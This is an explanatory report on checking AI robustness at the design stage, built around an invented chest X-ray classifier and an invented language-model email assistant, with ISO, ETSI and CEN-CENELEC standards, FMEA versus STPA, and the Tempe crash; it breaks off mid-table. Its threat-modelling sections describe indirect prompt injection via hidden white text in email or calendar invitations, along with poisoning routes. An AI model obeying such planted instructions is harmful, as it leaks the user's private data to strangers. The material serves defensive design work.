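# Checking the robustness of an AI system at the design stage

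## What a robustness check at the design stage is

A robustness check at the design stage is a structured examination of an unfinished AI system. Reviewers read the plan for the system, examine the planned safeguards and the evidence for them, and judge whether the system is likely to keep working when inputs are noisy, conditions are unfamiliar, a component fails or someone attacks the system. They then record a decision about the design.

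Robustness here means the ability of an AI system to keep its required performance under stated disturbances, unusual conditions, faults or attacks. A draft standard on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC 24029-3, 2025) defines it more broadly, as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No design can meet that definition, and no team could check whether one did. Under the narrower definition, a team has to write down what the system must withstand, and it bases the rest of the check on that list.

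The design stage begins with defining the system's purpose and ends with choosing its architecture, data plan and safeguards. Formal verification and validation come later, when testers determine whether the built system meets its requirements and suits its intended use.

### Two invented examples

This report uses two invented systems as examples throughout. The first is a classifier that flags suspected collapsed lung on chest X-rays of adults. It processes 10,000 images a day from three scanner models. Its planned baseline sensitivity is 92%, which means that under ordinary conditions it is expected to flag 92 of every 100 images that show a collapsed lung and miss the other eight.

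The second, also invented, is an email assistant that runs on a language model. It reads incoming mail, searches a calendar, and drafts and sends replies. Anyone who has the user's email address can therefore send text to the model, and the model can act on it.

### Which performance, and against which changes

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the robustness duty in the EU's AI Act, divides robustness into two questions that a team can answer for a particular system. The first, robustness *of what*, is which performance must hold. The second, robustness *to what*, is which changes it must hold against. These questions replace the definition most people would give, "small changes in input cause small changes in output", which doesn't specify which changes count as small, which output is meant, or how far it may move.

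To answer the first question, the team has to decide which errors do the most harm. For a filter that picks safe videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues would protect precision, the share of approved videos that are harmless, because blocking a few good videos is better than showing a bad one. For a camera system that looks for shoplifters, a shop may prefer recall, the share of thieves the system catches, and accept false alerts. Recall is what doctors call sensitivity, so the invented classifier's 92% is a recall figure. The team has to limit false alarms as well as keep sensitivity steady, because a classifier that flagged every blurred image would have 100% sensitivity on those images but give the radiologists too many false alarms to handle.

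Robustness is harder to define for the invented assistant. Its replies may vary in wording without harm, and sometimes they must change, such as when a sender moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft requires a team to specify whether a perturbation (a specified change to an input or operating condition that the system may meet) should leave the output unchanged or shift it within a limit. For the assistant, the performance to protect is closer to "answers the question the sender asked, and discloses nothing the user would not disclose".

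The second question can distinguish systems that look alike. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model, that look for disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers ran six kinds of attack on it, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on an American collection, without using any attacks. Both studies measure performance before and after the change by the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Even so, a hospital could learn almost nothing about the risk in the second study from a good result in the first.

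### In-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial robustness

Changes also differ in how they relate to the domain of use, which is the set of inputs and conditions the system is meant to handle. Attributes with stated limits describe this domain. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives the example of a face-capture network whose domain has a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels.

In-domain robustness concerns difficult conditions inside those limits. The example in the 24029-3 draft is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, which has to cope with a cheap microphone or other people talking in the background. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs beyond the limits, such as Austrian German for the same recogniser. Users will still want to know how the system handles such inputs. Often it is required to refuse them. If the invented classifier, which is for adults, receives a child's X-ray,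 the best it can do is decline to classify the image and pass it to a person.

Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make the system behave wrongly. For example, a stranger might send the invented assistant a friendly message with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to reply with the user's appointments for the week. Such a message can fall well within the domain of use, since it is ordinary mail in ordinary language. A team that has tested thoroughly for noise and unfamiliar inputs may still not know how the assistant would respond to it.

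These categories are a poor fit for cases where inputs arrive in different proportions than the designers assumed. Suppose a speech recogniser's designers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in practice 80% are male. Every recording lies inside the domain, yet the overall accuracy can differ from the figure the designers measured. ISO/IEC also count this as a robustness concern, which they call "out-of-distribution". The hypothetical classifier would have this problem if one of its three scanner models began to supply most of the images.

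### Where the design stage lies in the life cycle

The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) lists eight stages in the life of an AI system, from inception to retirement. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 assigns robustness work to each stage.

| Stage | Robustness work | In the design stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | State the robustness objectives, the metrics and the perturbations, with reasons | Yes |
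| Design and development | Describe the data, prepare test data and scenarios, add newly found risks | The early part |
| Verification and validation | Measure the built network against its thresholds, for single perturbations and for combinations | No |
| Deployment | Check the effect of new hardware or changed numerical precision | No |
| Operation and monitoring | Test regularly on data from actual use | No |
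| Continuous validation | Reassess a network that goes on learning, on old and new data | No |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier assessments and document what has changed | No |
| Retirement | Make a last assessment for the designers of the next system | No |

The design stage thus covers all of inception, and design and development up to the point where the team fixes the architecture, the data plan and the safeguards. Building and training the final model come later in the ISO design and development stage. Standard 24029-2 similarly separates robustness work during development, such as identifying which features a network recognises, from measuring perturbations during verification and validation.

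Real projects do not follow the stages in order. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 5338* (2024), an unaltered adoption of the international standard on AI life cycle processes, allows stages to overlap and repeat, and a team to return to design after verification. A team that reopens the design also reopens the robustness check. The same standard places the choice between an AI system and a traditional one at the end of inception, so a check that starts early enough can still lead a team to choose a traditional system.

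### What a team can test with no finished system

Tamponi and colleagues note that robustness evaluation assumes a fully trained and tested system, because nobody can measure a drop in performance without a baseline. A design-stage check therefore cannot produce robustness figures for the finished classifier. But a team can still check whether the plan is coherent and collect design evidence, meaning analyses, reviews, calculations and trial results from before the system is complete.

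A robustness check at the design stage naturally starts with documents, because they exist before the system does. The final draft of ISO/IEC specification 42119-2 on testing AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers document reviews, including inspections, walkthroughs and technical reviews, as well as tests that run software. Someone who reads the data plan of the invented classifier might notice, without any computing, that all the training images come from two of the three scanner models, which is a serious robustness problem.

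Calculations take only slightly more effort. Suppose the designers want to run every image through the model several times, with slight alterations, to see whether the answer stays the same. Ten thousand images a day is one every 8.6 seconds if they arrive evenly around the clock, and they will arrive faster on a busy morning. From these figures, the designers can work out whether the planned hardware can keep up. If it can't, the check is likely to be switched off in the first busy week.

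The team can also run some tests at this stage. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises suppliers to consider a proof of concept before deployment, and a rough prototype of the classifier, trained on a public set of X-rays, would serve as one. If the invented assistant will use a vendor's existing language model, the team can test that model with hostile emails before writing any of the assistant's own code. Engineers can also simulate some conditions by darkening or blurring existing X-rays to imitate a bad exposure, or by setting up a mailbox of messages from fictitious people. These tests all use stand-ins, so their results apply to the real system only as far as the two resemble each other. For example, a blurred copy of a sharp X-ray may not look much like the image of a patient who moved.

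### Planned, suited, shown to work

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government bodies, tells teams to start testing work at planning and design. Typical outputs of that phase include a risk register, target values for performance and a checklist of legal and ethical requirements. One suggested metric is the number of high-risk items in the first risk assessment. These are sensible, but a team could produce all of them without knowing whether any safeguard works.

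A reviewer therefore needs to know, separately, whether each measure is planned, whether it is suited to the risk, and whether there is evidence that it works. A measure is any technical or organisational step meant to prevent, detect or limit a loss of robustness.

To count as planned, a measure should appear in the design documents with a place in the architecture and a person responsible for it. An intention to "harden the model" does not count as a measure.

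To show that a measure is suitable, a team has to explain how it would work against the problem in question, because good engineering habits can mislead. Batch normalisation, for example, is a common technique that rescales the signals between a network's layers during training, and it tends to improve accuracy. But Tamponi and colleagues cite findings that it also makes adversarial attacks easier in some models. A team that listed it as a general quality measure would be right about ordinary performance but might be wrong about the attack it was worried about.

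Evidence of robustness can be too weak to rely on. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the results. According to the same paper, doing this with low-quality data can lead a team to overestimate robustness, because the model holds up against weaker attacks such as projected gradient descent, which changes an input step by step in the direction that increases the model's error. The team's conclusion is then wrong even though it planned a measure that suits the risk and ran a test.

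Suppose the plan for the invented assistant requires the user to approve each reply before it goes out. This measure suits the white-text attack fairly well, because the user would see the appointments in the draft. But nobody can tell from the architecture whether users will still read drafts before clicking "approve" after two hundred harmless ones. At the design stage, designers often have no evidence yet that a measure works, which is acceptable if the record names the trial that will supply the evidence.

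The whole check, in order, runs as follows:

1. Describe the domain of use, the perturbations and the threat model, which sets out who may attack, what they know and can reach, and what they want.
2. Set the thresholds and plan the tests.
3. Examine the measures inside the model, such as its training data and training method.
4. Examine the measures around the model, such as input filters, permissions and human approval.
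5. Review the design as a whole and try out prototypes and components.
6. Record the evidence, the decision and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the measures in place.
7. Hand the evidence on to verification and validation and to any assurance case, a structured argument that the system has a stated property in a stated setting.

### Do late fixes really cost more?

The usual reason for doing this work early is money. According to O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, studies of large software projects by IBM, GTE, TRW and Bell Labs in the 1970s found fairly consistently that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as one in the requirements phase. The software engineer Barry Boehm made the ratio famous in a 1981 book that summarised the studies. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) still listed the claim first but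 softened it by adding the word "often". They gave a ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and noted that good architecture lowers the ratio even in large critical ones by confining most fixes to small modules.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, went looking for the effect and had trouble finding it. They began with the literature, where nearly every citation led back to the 1981 book or to related work. One published table cited nine supposed studies of the matter; a single entry rested on real project data, and four were fictitious examples. They then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. For each defect they took the time spent on the activity that removed it, divided by the number of defects that activity removed. These are some of the medians, in minutes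 per defect:

| Where the error entered | Fixed in that phase's own review | Fixed in integration test | Fixed in system test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

These numbers drift upward somewhat, but the spread within each group was so wide that the differences were not statistically significant. The one significant increase was in errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in a unit test.

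The study has limits that affect how much it overturns. The projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days. The data also stop before delivery, while the famous ratio is about what happens after it. Menzies and colleagues fairly reply that the older curves already climb steeply before delivery, by a factor of about 40 at acceptance testing, and that nothing of the kind appears in their data. A more serious limit is that the teams all used the Team Software Process, a method with reviews built into each phase, and removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Because these teams already checked early, we cannot tell from the study how much effort late fixes take for teams that do not. About a quarter of the fixes were also simple documentation changes, and the average defect is not the kind a design-stage check looks for.

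So nobody should justify a design-stage check by multiplying expected defects by 100. A narrower claim is better supported. Menzies and colleagues allow that the effect may persist for baseline architecture, the early decisions that everything else rests on, and they contrast the design of an aircraft carrier with the software for its radar displays. Boehm and Basili describe a pattern even more relevant to robustness, because robustness requirements are almost by definition what they call "off-nominal requirements". Teams design for the normal case, try to accommodate these requirements late, and break the architecture, the design and the code in doing so.

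### Choices that are costly to reverse

None of those figures comes from AI projects, so for AI systems the argument has to rest on how they are built. Four kinds of design choice are especially relevant.

Sensors are the clearest example, because later training cannot recover detail that a scanner never recorded, and a hospital will not replace its scanners to suit a classifier. If the hypothetical classifier needs a finer image than one of the three scanner models can produce, the team has to know before it promises to support that model.

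Data collection is also hard to redo after training. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that contracts for training data, and the acceptance of datasets, are very hard to formalise, and it lists costs, continuity and data rights among the difficulties. A team that discovers after training that its data has no images from one scanner model has to renegotiate, collect more data and pay radiologists to label it. The team then has to retrain, and the same text warns that experiments can need long training periods before a model is acceptable.

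After swapping the base model of the invented assistant, the team would have to gather most of its evidence again, even though the swap itself may change only one line of code. The team will have tuned its prompts and filters to the original model's quirks, and its test results apply only to that model.

An administrator can revoke a permission in a minute, but the decision to grant it can still be hard to reverse. Once users rely on an assistant that sends mail by itself, revoking that permission removes much of what they wanted from it, and no one can recall the messages it has already sent. Whether the assistant may send mail without approval is therefore a question for the first week of design. Decisions about prompts, filter rules and the classifier's flagging threshold can wait, provided the team tests again after each change.

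## Defining the conditions and attacks the system must withstand

The team lists the conditions the system must withstand: the inputs it should handle, how those inputs may change, how parts and people can go wrong together, and which attackers to expect. Any condition the team leaves out at this stage will probably stay out until the system encounters it in use.

### The domain of use as attributes with limits

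The attributes that describe a domain of use can be numbers, such as a patient's age, or categories, such as a scanner model. ISO/IEC acknowledge that some domains are harder to describe this way than others. Of the two invented examples, the chest X-ray one is easy to describe, because each image has a known format, comes from a known machine and shows one part of the body. The email assistant's domain is hard to describe because, although the team can limit the language and length of a message, no scale measures how ordinary a request is.

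A first description for the invented classifier might look like this. The limits are written in words, and the team turns them into numbers when it sets its thresholds.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Perturbation to withstand | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner model | The three models in use | A software update alters the contrast of one model's images | A fourth model |
| Patient position | Upright or lying in bed, front or back view | The patient has turned slightly or slumped | Side views |
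| Exposure | The range that radiographers accept as readable | An image near the dark or light end of that range | Images that radiographers would repeat |
| Image noise | Up to the level of the noisiest of the three scanners | More grain than usual, as with a large patient | Noise that hides the edge of the lung |
| Missing metadata | Age and scanner model present, other fields optional | The position field is blank or wrong | No age, or no scanner model |
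| Patient's age | Adults | None | Children's images, which the classifier should pass to a person |

Some of these rows depend on others. For example, the classifier needs the patient's age from the metadata to reject a child's image, so an empty age field disables the check in the last row.

ISO/IEC also want the description to cover the expected distribution of the data, such as each scanner model's share of the images. People need this record to notice when the shares change.

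### Deriving perturbations from the top down and from the bottom up

The team can fill the third column in two ways. The top-down way starts from the domain and breaks it into parts. ISO/IEC give the example of a self-driving car, whose surroundings divide into weather, lighting and road conditions. An X-ray image passes through a chain of people and machines, so the classifier's designers can look for challenges at each step. Patients move, vary in size and have implants. Radiographers choose the exposure and position the patient. Scanners age, and the hospital network may compress images or drop fields. The team can do this before looking at any images, and ISO/IEC recommend it for the inception stage. They also ask the team to state and justify the type, variability and intensity of each challenge.

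The bottom-up approach starts from problems that have already occurred. A new system has no failures of its own to study, so the team has to use failures recorded elsewhere, for example in the images that radiographers had to repeat, the scanners' service logs, and radiologists' complaints about earlier software. These sources reveal problems that engineers would be unlikely to think of. For example, a fold of skin pressed against the detector can look very much like the edge of a collapsed lung. Most radiologists know this, but engineers would not discover it by breaking the domain down into exposure, noise and position. However, field data don't include problems that have not happened yet.

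Perturbations also combine. If the team distinguishes three scanners, two positions, three levels of exposure, two levels of noise, and complete or incomplete metadata, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, and few teams will have enough images of collapsed lungs to test them all. ISO/IEC require tests only on "meaningful" combinations and leave the team to decide which those are. A good rule is to look for conditions with a common cause. A patient who is too ill to stand has the X-ray in bed, often from a portable scanner and with an exposure that is harder to control. When a patient is lying down, the escaped air also tends to collect at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see than at the top. Because these conditions occur together in some of the sickest patients, their combination should have its own row.

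### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. An automated driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

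The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her movement to predict her path. It treated her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane. It did not place her in the car's path and detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

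At that point the system delayed braking for one second. The designers had built in this delay for emergencies because they were worried about violent braking at false alarms. It gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because the designers had ruled out hard braking when it could only make a collision less severe. The car was traveling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

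The omission left the car too little room to stop. Within the system's own braking limits, the car would have needed about 40 metres to stop from 44 mph. It had more than twice that distance when the radar first detected her, but just over 20 metres when the system recognised the emergency.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The company's inadequate safety risk assessment was one of several contributing factors. The gap in the design therefore did not cause the death by itself, but it was easy to foresee. Dividing pedestrians by where they cross would have revealed this case almost at once. The company had not closed the gap even though its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

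The system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so a list of broken parts would not have helped. The danger came from a combination of working parts: a classification that kept changing, a tracker that discarded its history, a delay meant to guard against false alarms, and an operator who had stopped watching. A team needs hazard analysis as well as a list of inputs to find dangers like this.

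### Two methods of hazard analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the parts of a system and work out how each could fail and what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts start with the losses to avoid, then examine who or what gives commands and which commands could be dangerous. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) matches the steps of the two methods roughly as follows.

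| Task | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Split it into subsystems and components | Draw the whole as a diagram of commands and feedback, and name the main hazards |
| Assign functions | State what each component does | No separate step |
| Find what can go wrong | List the ways each component can fail, and the effects | Ask of each command whether it could be missing, unsafe, badly timed, or stopped too early or too late |
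| Find causes | Part of the same step | Trace how each unsafe command could come about |
| Rank the results | Score each failure | No step for this |
| Plan countermeasures | Specify ways to avoid the failure or limit the risk | Design new controls or evaluate existing ones |

For the invented classifier, an FMEA would note that the component that reads metadata might return the wrong age, causing the classifier to process a child's image. STPA would examine how the command "flag this image" could cause harm. If the flag is missing, a patient with a collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue. A false alarm takes a radiologist away from another patient. A late flag arrives after the radiologist has read the image and moved on. Every component may be working to specification when this happens, so an analyst who asks only how parts fail could easily miss it.

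FMEA ranks failures by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Sulaman and colleagues used a version in which each score runs from 1 to 5, so the risk priority number lies between 1 and 125. They analysed a system that brakes a car automatically, and a failure to switch back to manual braking received 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the joint highest score. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors received 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest of all 21 entries, despite the top score for severity. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be misleading in such cases. The likelihood of an attack depends on whether someone wants to carry it out and knows how, and it can rise suddenly when a method becomes public. Teams should not remove an attack from the list because its priority number is low.

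### What each method finds

Supporters of STPA say it finds more hazards from software, human error and interactions than older methods do. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who had compared it with methods such as FMEA had helped to develop it. In their own study, Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to one collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already carried out the STPA for an earlier study. Another, who had long experience of safety-critical systems, did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The author who had done the STPA then matched the two lists, and the other reviewed the matches.

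STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. A diagram in the paper shows that both methods found 13, STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8, but the paper's row-by-row list has 11 from STPA alone. The counts differ because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA ones. If each broad hazard counts once, the methods share 11 hazards, STPA adds another 11 and FMEA adds 8.

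STPA and FMEA each found hazards that the other missed. Braking with no obstacle ahead appears only in the STPA results, while the false sensor and an operating system too slow to keep up appear only in the FMEA results. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for signals that arrive late or not at all. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods deliver similar results, which seems fair for the totals, but a team that used only one would have missed roughly a third of the hazards.

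This is one study of one fairly simple system, with one analyst per method, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Neither analyst found any hazards involving human error, an omission that looks more serious after the Tempe crash. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it relies on a driver to notice a warning and respond.

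Radiotherapy offers a larger body of experience. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 hazard analyses, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One team in the review applied both to the same form of radiosurgery. Its FMEA listed 132 failure modes and rated eight of them above the high-risk threshold. Its STPA listed 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them, but did not rank them. A team that chooses STPA should therefore allow time to read the results and plan how to prioritize them.

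For the invented classifier, FMEA suits the chain from scanner to model, where the parts are distinct and their failures fairly well known, while STPA suits the work radiologists and software do together. The email assistant has few parts, and most of its hazards come from how it uses them, so STPA is the better place to start.

### Hazard analysis applied to AI

Engineers have recently adapted both methods to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures that arise from data, models, tools, people, attackers and governance. Analysts using it list each failure's causes, observable signals and controls. Its examples include shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an incidental feature of its training data, and a change in the format of an outside tool's output. It also adds planning and action failures for systems that act on their own. A checker can use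 these categories to find gaps in an existing FMEA.

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to the kind of work the invented classifier would do. They began with four losses, among them harm to the patient and delayed or incorrect treatment, and then identified hazards that could lead to them. These include two that a list of inputs would miss: clinicians may rely too heavily on the system, or they may distrust it and ignore correct results. But the study deliberately left out poor data, algorithm failures and the imaging equipment, so a hospital that used only its hazards would overlook problems with scanners.

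*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the email assistant. It describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent's email to colleagues then reveals the reason, although nobody attacked the system and no component failed.

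To find such cases in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA:

1. List the people the system affects, including those who never use it, such as the other people at a meeting.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value prompt news, so another is a late notice.
3. Ask which behaviour of the system could bring about each loss.
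4. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements for them.

Their example ends with two requirements. Notices must leave out private information unless the user explicitly authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. These requirements are in tension because the agent could disclose too much in any notice it sends. It is better to discover this during design than after launch. So far Doshi and colleagues have tested the approach only on a formal model of such an agent, which provides weaker evidence than a trial with a working one.

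The same questions apply to the "send reply" command in the invented assistant. A missing reply could leave an urgent question unanswered. An unsafe one might disclose an appointment or go to the wrong person. A reply might also go out before the user has corrected the calendar. If the sender uses an assistant too, the two could keep answering each other indefinitely.

The main obstacle to all this is the effort it takes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and describes a tool that uses a language model to help with it. The paper then applies STPA to the tool and finds new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A team that uses such a tool should protect its system description as well as it protects its code.

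### Threat modelling

The calendar leak happened by accident. Threat modelling looks for what someone could bring about on purpose, and it needs four kinds of information:

- Assets are whatever an attacker may want to steal, damage or misuse. The assistant's assets include the mailbox, the calendar and the ability to write in the user's name.
- Entry points are the places where an outsider's data or commands can get in.
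- Knowledge and access describe the attacker's position. One attacker may have only an email address. Another may have an account on the same product, on which to practise, and a third may work for the supplier.
- Goals determine which outcome counts as a success. Someone who wants one particular appointment will act differently from someone who wants to make the assistant useless.

Provision 5.1.3 of EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks ("shall"). It recommends ("should") regular reviews and coverage of attacks specific to AI, and gives three examples: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out sensitive facts about its training data. In membership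 inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in that data. Both threaten patients' privacy more than the classifier's accuracy. The standard's introduction mentions hidden instructions, the most obvious threat to the email assistant, but this provision does not, so a team that copied only the three examples into its threat model would miss that threat.

The provision also requires the team to repeat the threat analysis when it adds a setting or configuration option. Developers must manage the risk from functions that the system does not need. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the assistant's language model can read images but the assistant needs only text, every picture in an email is an unnecessary entry point for an attack. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell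 the users.

The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out the work in order. Clause 6 covers the circumstances, including the system's context and assets; clause 7 its vulnerabilities; clause 8 the threats; and clause 9 the resulting risks. The assistant's vulnerability is that its model receives both the user's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input, text. The threat is that someone exploits this. The vulnerability exists even if nobody has yet tried to exploit it, so the team can record it without guessing who might. The risk depends on how probable and how severe the harm would be, and under clause 9 the team also decides which risks to accept.

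CEN-CENELEC distinguish four attacks that matter for robustness:

- In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data that developers use to train a model. The definition also covers data that a finished system looks up while it is running.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the developers build on.
- Adversarial examples are adversarial inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones.
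- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the system will later process, as with the white text in a stranger's email. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the instructions to the system as input.

### Attack routes into the email assistant

For the invented assistant, these attacks come in by different routes and require different things of the attacker.

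| Route | What the attacker needs | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an incoming email, visible or hidden | The user's address | The assistant discloses appointments or sends a message in the user's name |
| An invitation in the calendar | The address, and a calendar that accepts outside invitations | Instructions wait until the assistant searches the calendar for another reason |
| Mail from a contact's hijacked account | Control of that account | The same harms, from a sender the user trusts |
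| Examples that developers use to tune the assistant | A way to add text to them, such as a feedback form | Wrong behaviour for every user |
| The vendor's language model | Access to the vendor or to a distributor | Faults that ordinary tests may not trigger |
| Prompts and settings | A developer's or administrator's rights | Safeguards disappear with no visible change |

Almost anyone can use the routes at the top of the table, but each attack reaches only one mailbox at a time. The routes lower down require more of the attacker and can affect every user at once. A team that thinks only of strangers will tend to overlook the lower rows, while a team with a background in corporate security may overlook the upper ones. Designers can easily miss the calendar row because they think of the calendar as the user's own data, but other people can often write to it.

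Nearly all the consequences in the upper rows depend on what the assistant is permitted to do. ETSI requires developers to grant a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and they can use the threat model to see what an attacker would gain from each one. The choice of defences comes later in the check.

The classifier's threat model may be much shorter. To alter an X-ray, an attacker would normally need access to the hospital's network, and with that access could do worse things more easily. A short threat model is acceptable if the team records this reasoning. It should still cover the training images, particularly if the team downloads some from a public collection.

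### Signs of an incomplete list

Reviewers have to judge these lists without knowing what is missing. A list's length is a poor guide to its completeness. Among the radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues collected, FMEAs of the general course of treatment contain from 11 to 216 failure modes, mostly because some teams divide the work more finely than others. Other signs are more useful, and each suggests something to try.

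- Every perturbation is one that image software can generate, such as noise, blur or rotation. The reviewer can take twenty recent images that gave radiologists trouble and ask which row covers each.
- The limits come without reasons. The reviewer can pick one and ask who chose it, and what happens just beyond it.
- All the failures belong to components. The reviewer can ask what happens when everything works but a person is late, busy or too trusting.
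- The conditions appear only one at a time. The reviewer can ask a radiographer which of them usually arrive together.
- The attackers are all strangers, or the threat model matches a standard's examples word for word. The reviewer can trace each input back to everyone who is able to write to it.
- Only engineers wrote the list. In the radiotherapy review physicists took part in 92% of the studies and physicians in 75%, but the radiation therapists or dosimetrists, who do much of the daily work, in only 71%.

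A more demanding check is to have two people list hazards separately and use the overlap to estimate the total, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one list has *a* entries, the other has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. In the collision-avoidance study, STPA has 22 entries and FMEA has 19 after merging, with 11 in common, so the estimate is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, which suggests that both missed about eight more. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and neither is quite true. Obvious hazards appear in both lists and make the estimate too low, while methods that cover different kinds of hazard make it too high. Even so, if the two lists hardly overlap, there is clear reason to keep looking.

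Language models can produce an extra list of possible failures with little effort. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, several models generated 190 failure modes for a radiotherapy planning tool that earlier studies had already analysed. The researchers removed 44 that were irrelevant or meaningless and 67 duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Most of these were probably minor, because their average priority number was 36 and radiotherapy teams often set the threshold for high risk at 100 or above. Someone who knows the system still has to review the suggestions, because more than half were of no use.

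### If nobody can list every condition

The world will always produce something that is on no list, and an engineer may object that this makes the whole exercise hopeless. ISO/IEC accept that no list can cover every way to specify unusual circumstances, and CEN-CENELEC state that AI-specific security risks "cannot be fully eliminated".

A design can still allow for conditions that nobody has named. For example, a classifier can decline any image that falls outside the limits of its domain, so its designers do not have to list every strange image. The difficulty then lies in detecting those images, which the team will have to test. The method fails for an image that fits the domain on every listed attribute but is odd in some other way.

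Another way is to start from the losses the system must prevent. The assistant might send a private appointment to a stranger for many reasons, but a rule that stops private data from leaving covers many of them at once, including some that nobody thought of. Sulaman and colleagues cite a related advantage of STPA, which is that analysts can stop refining causes as soon as they find an effective countermeasure.

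These provisions for the unknown need the same scrutiny as the lists. The software of the car in Tempe, for example, could label an object "other" when it could not identify it, and the designers had decided to treat anything with that label as stationary.

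## Setting robustness thresholds and planning the tests

A tester cannot test a listed condition such as "slightly rotated images" until the team decides how far an image may turn, which output must remain stable, and how often it may fail to do so. Most of the tests will run much later, on the built system, but the team should make these decisions at the design stage because people find it hard to choose a fair limit once they have seen the results.

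### From a condition to a testable requirement

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, describes a robustness claim as one that identifies the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for an acceptable result. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends writing such a claim by adding to an ordinary performance requirement the operating context in which it must hold. Testers can then check the same performance in one part of that context at a time.

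Two requirements for the invented X-ray classifier might look like this.

| Part | Noise requirement | Rotation requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the classifier flags | Flip rate, the share of images whose result changes |
| Perturbation range | Noise up to the level of the noisiest of the three scanners | Turns of up to 5 degrees either way |
| Threshold | At most 3 percentage points below baseline | Fewer than 1% of outputs flip |
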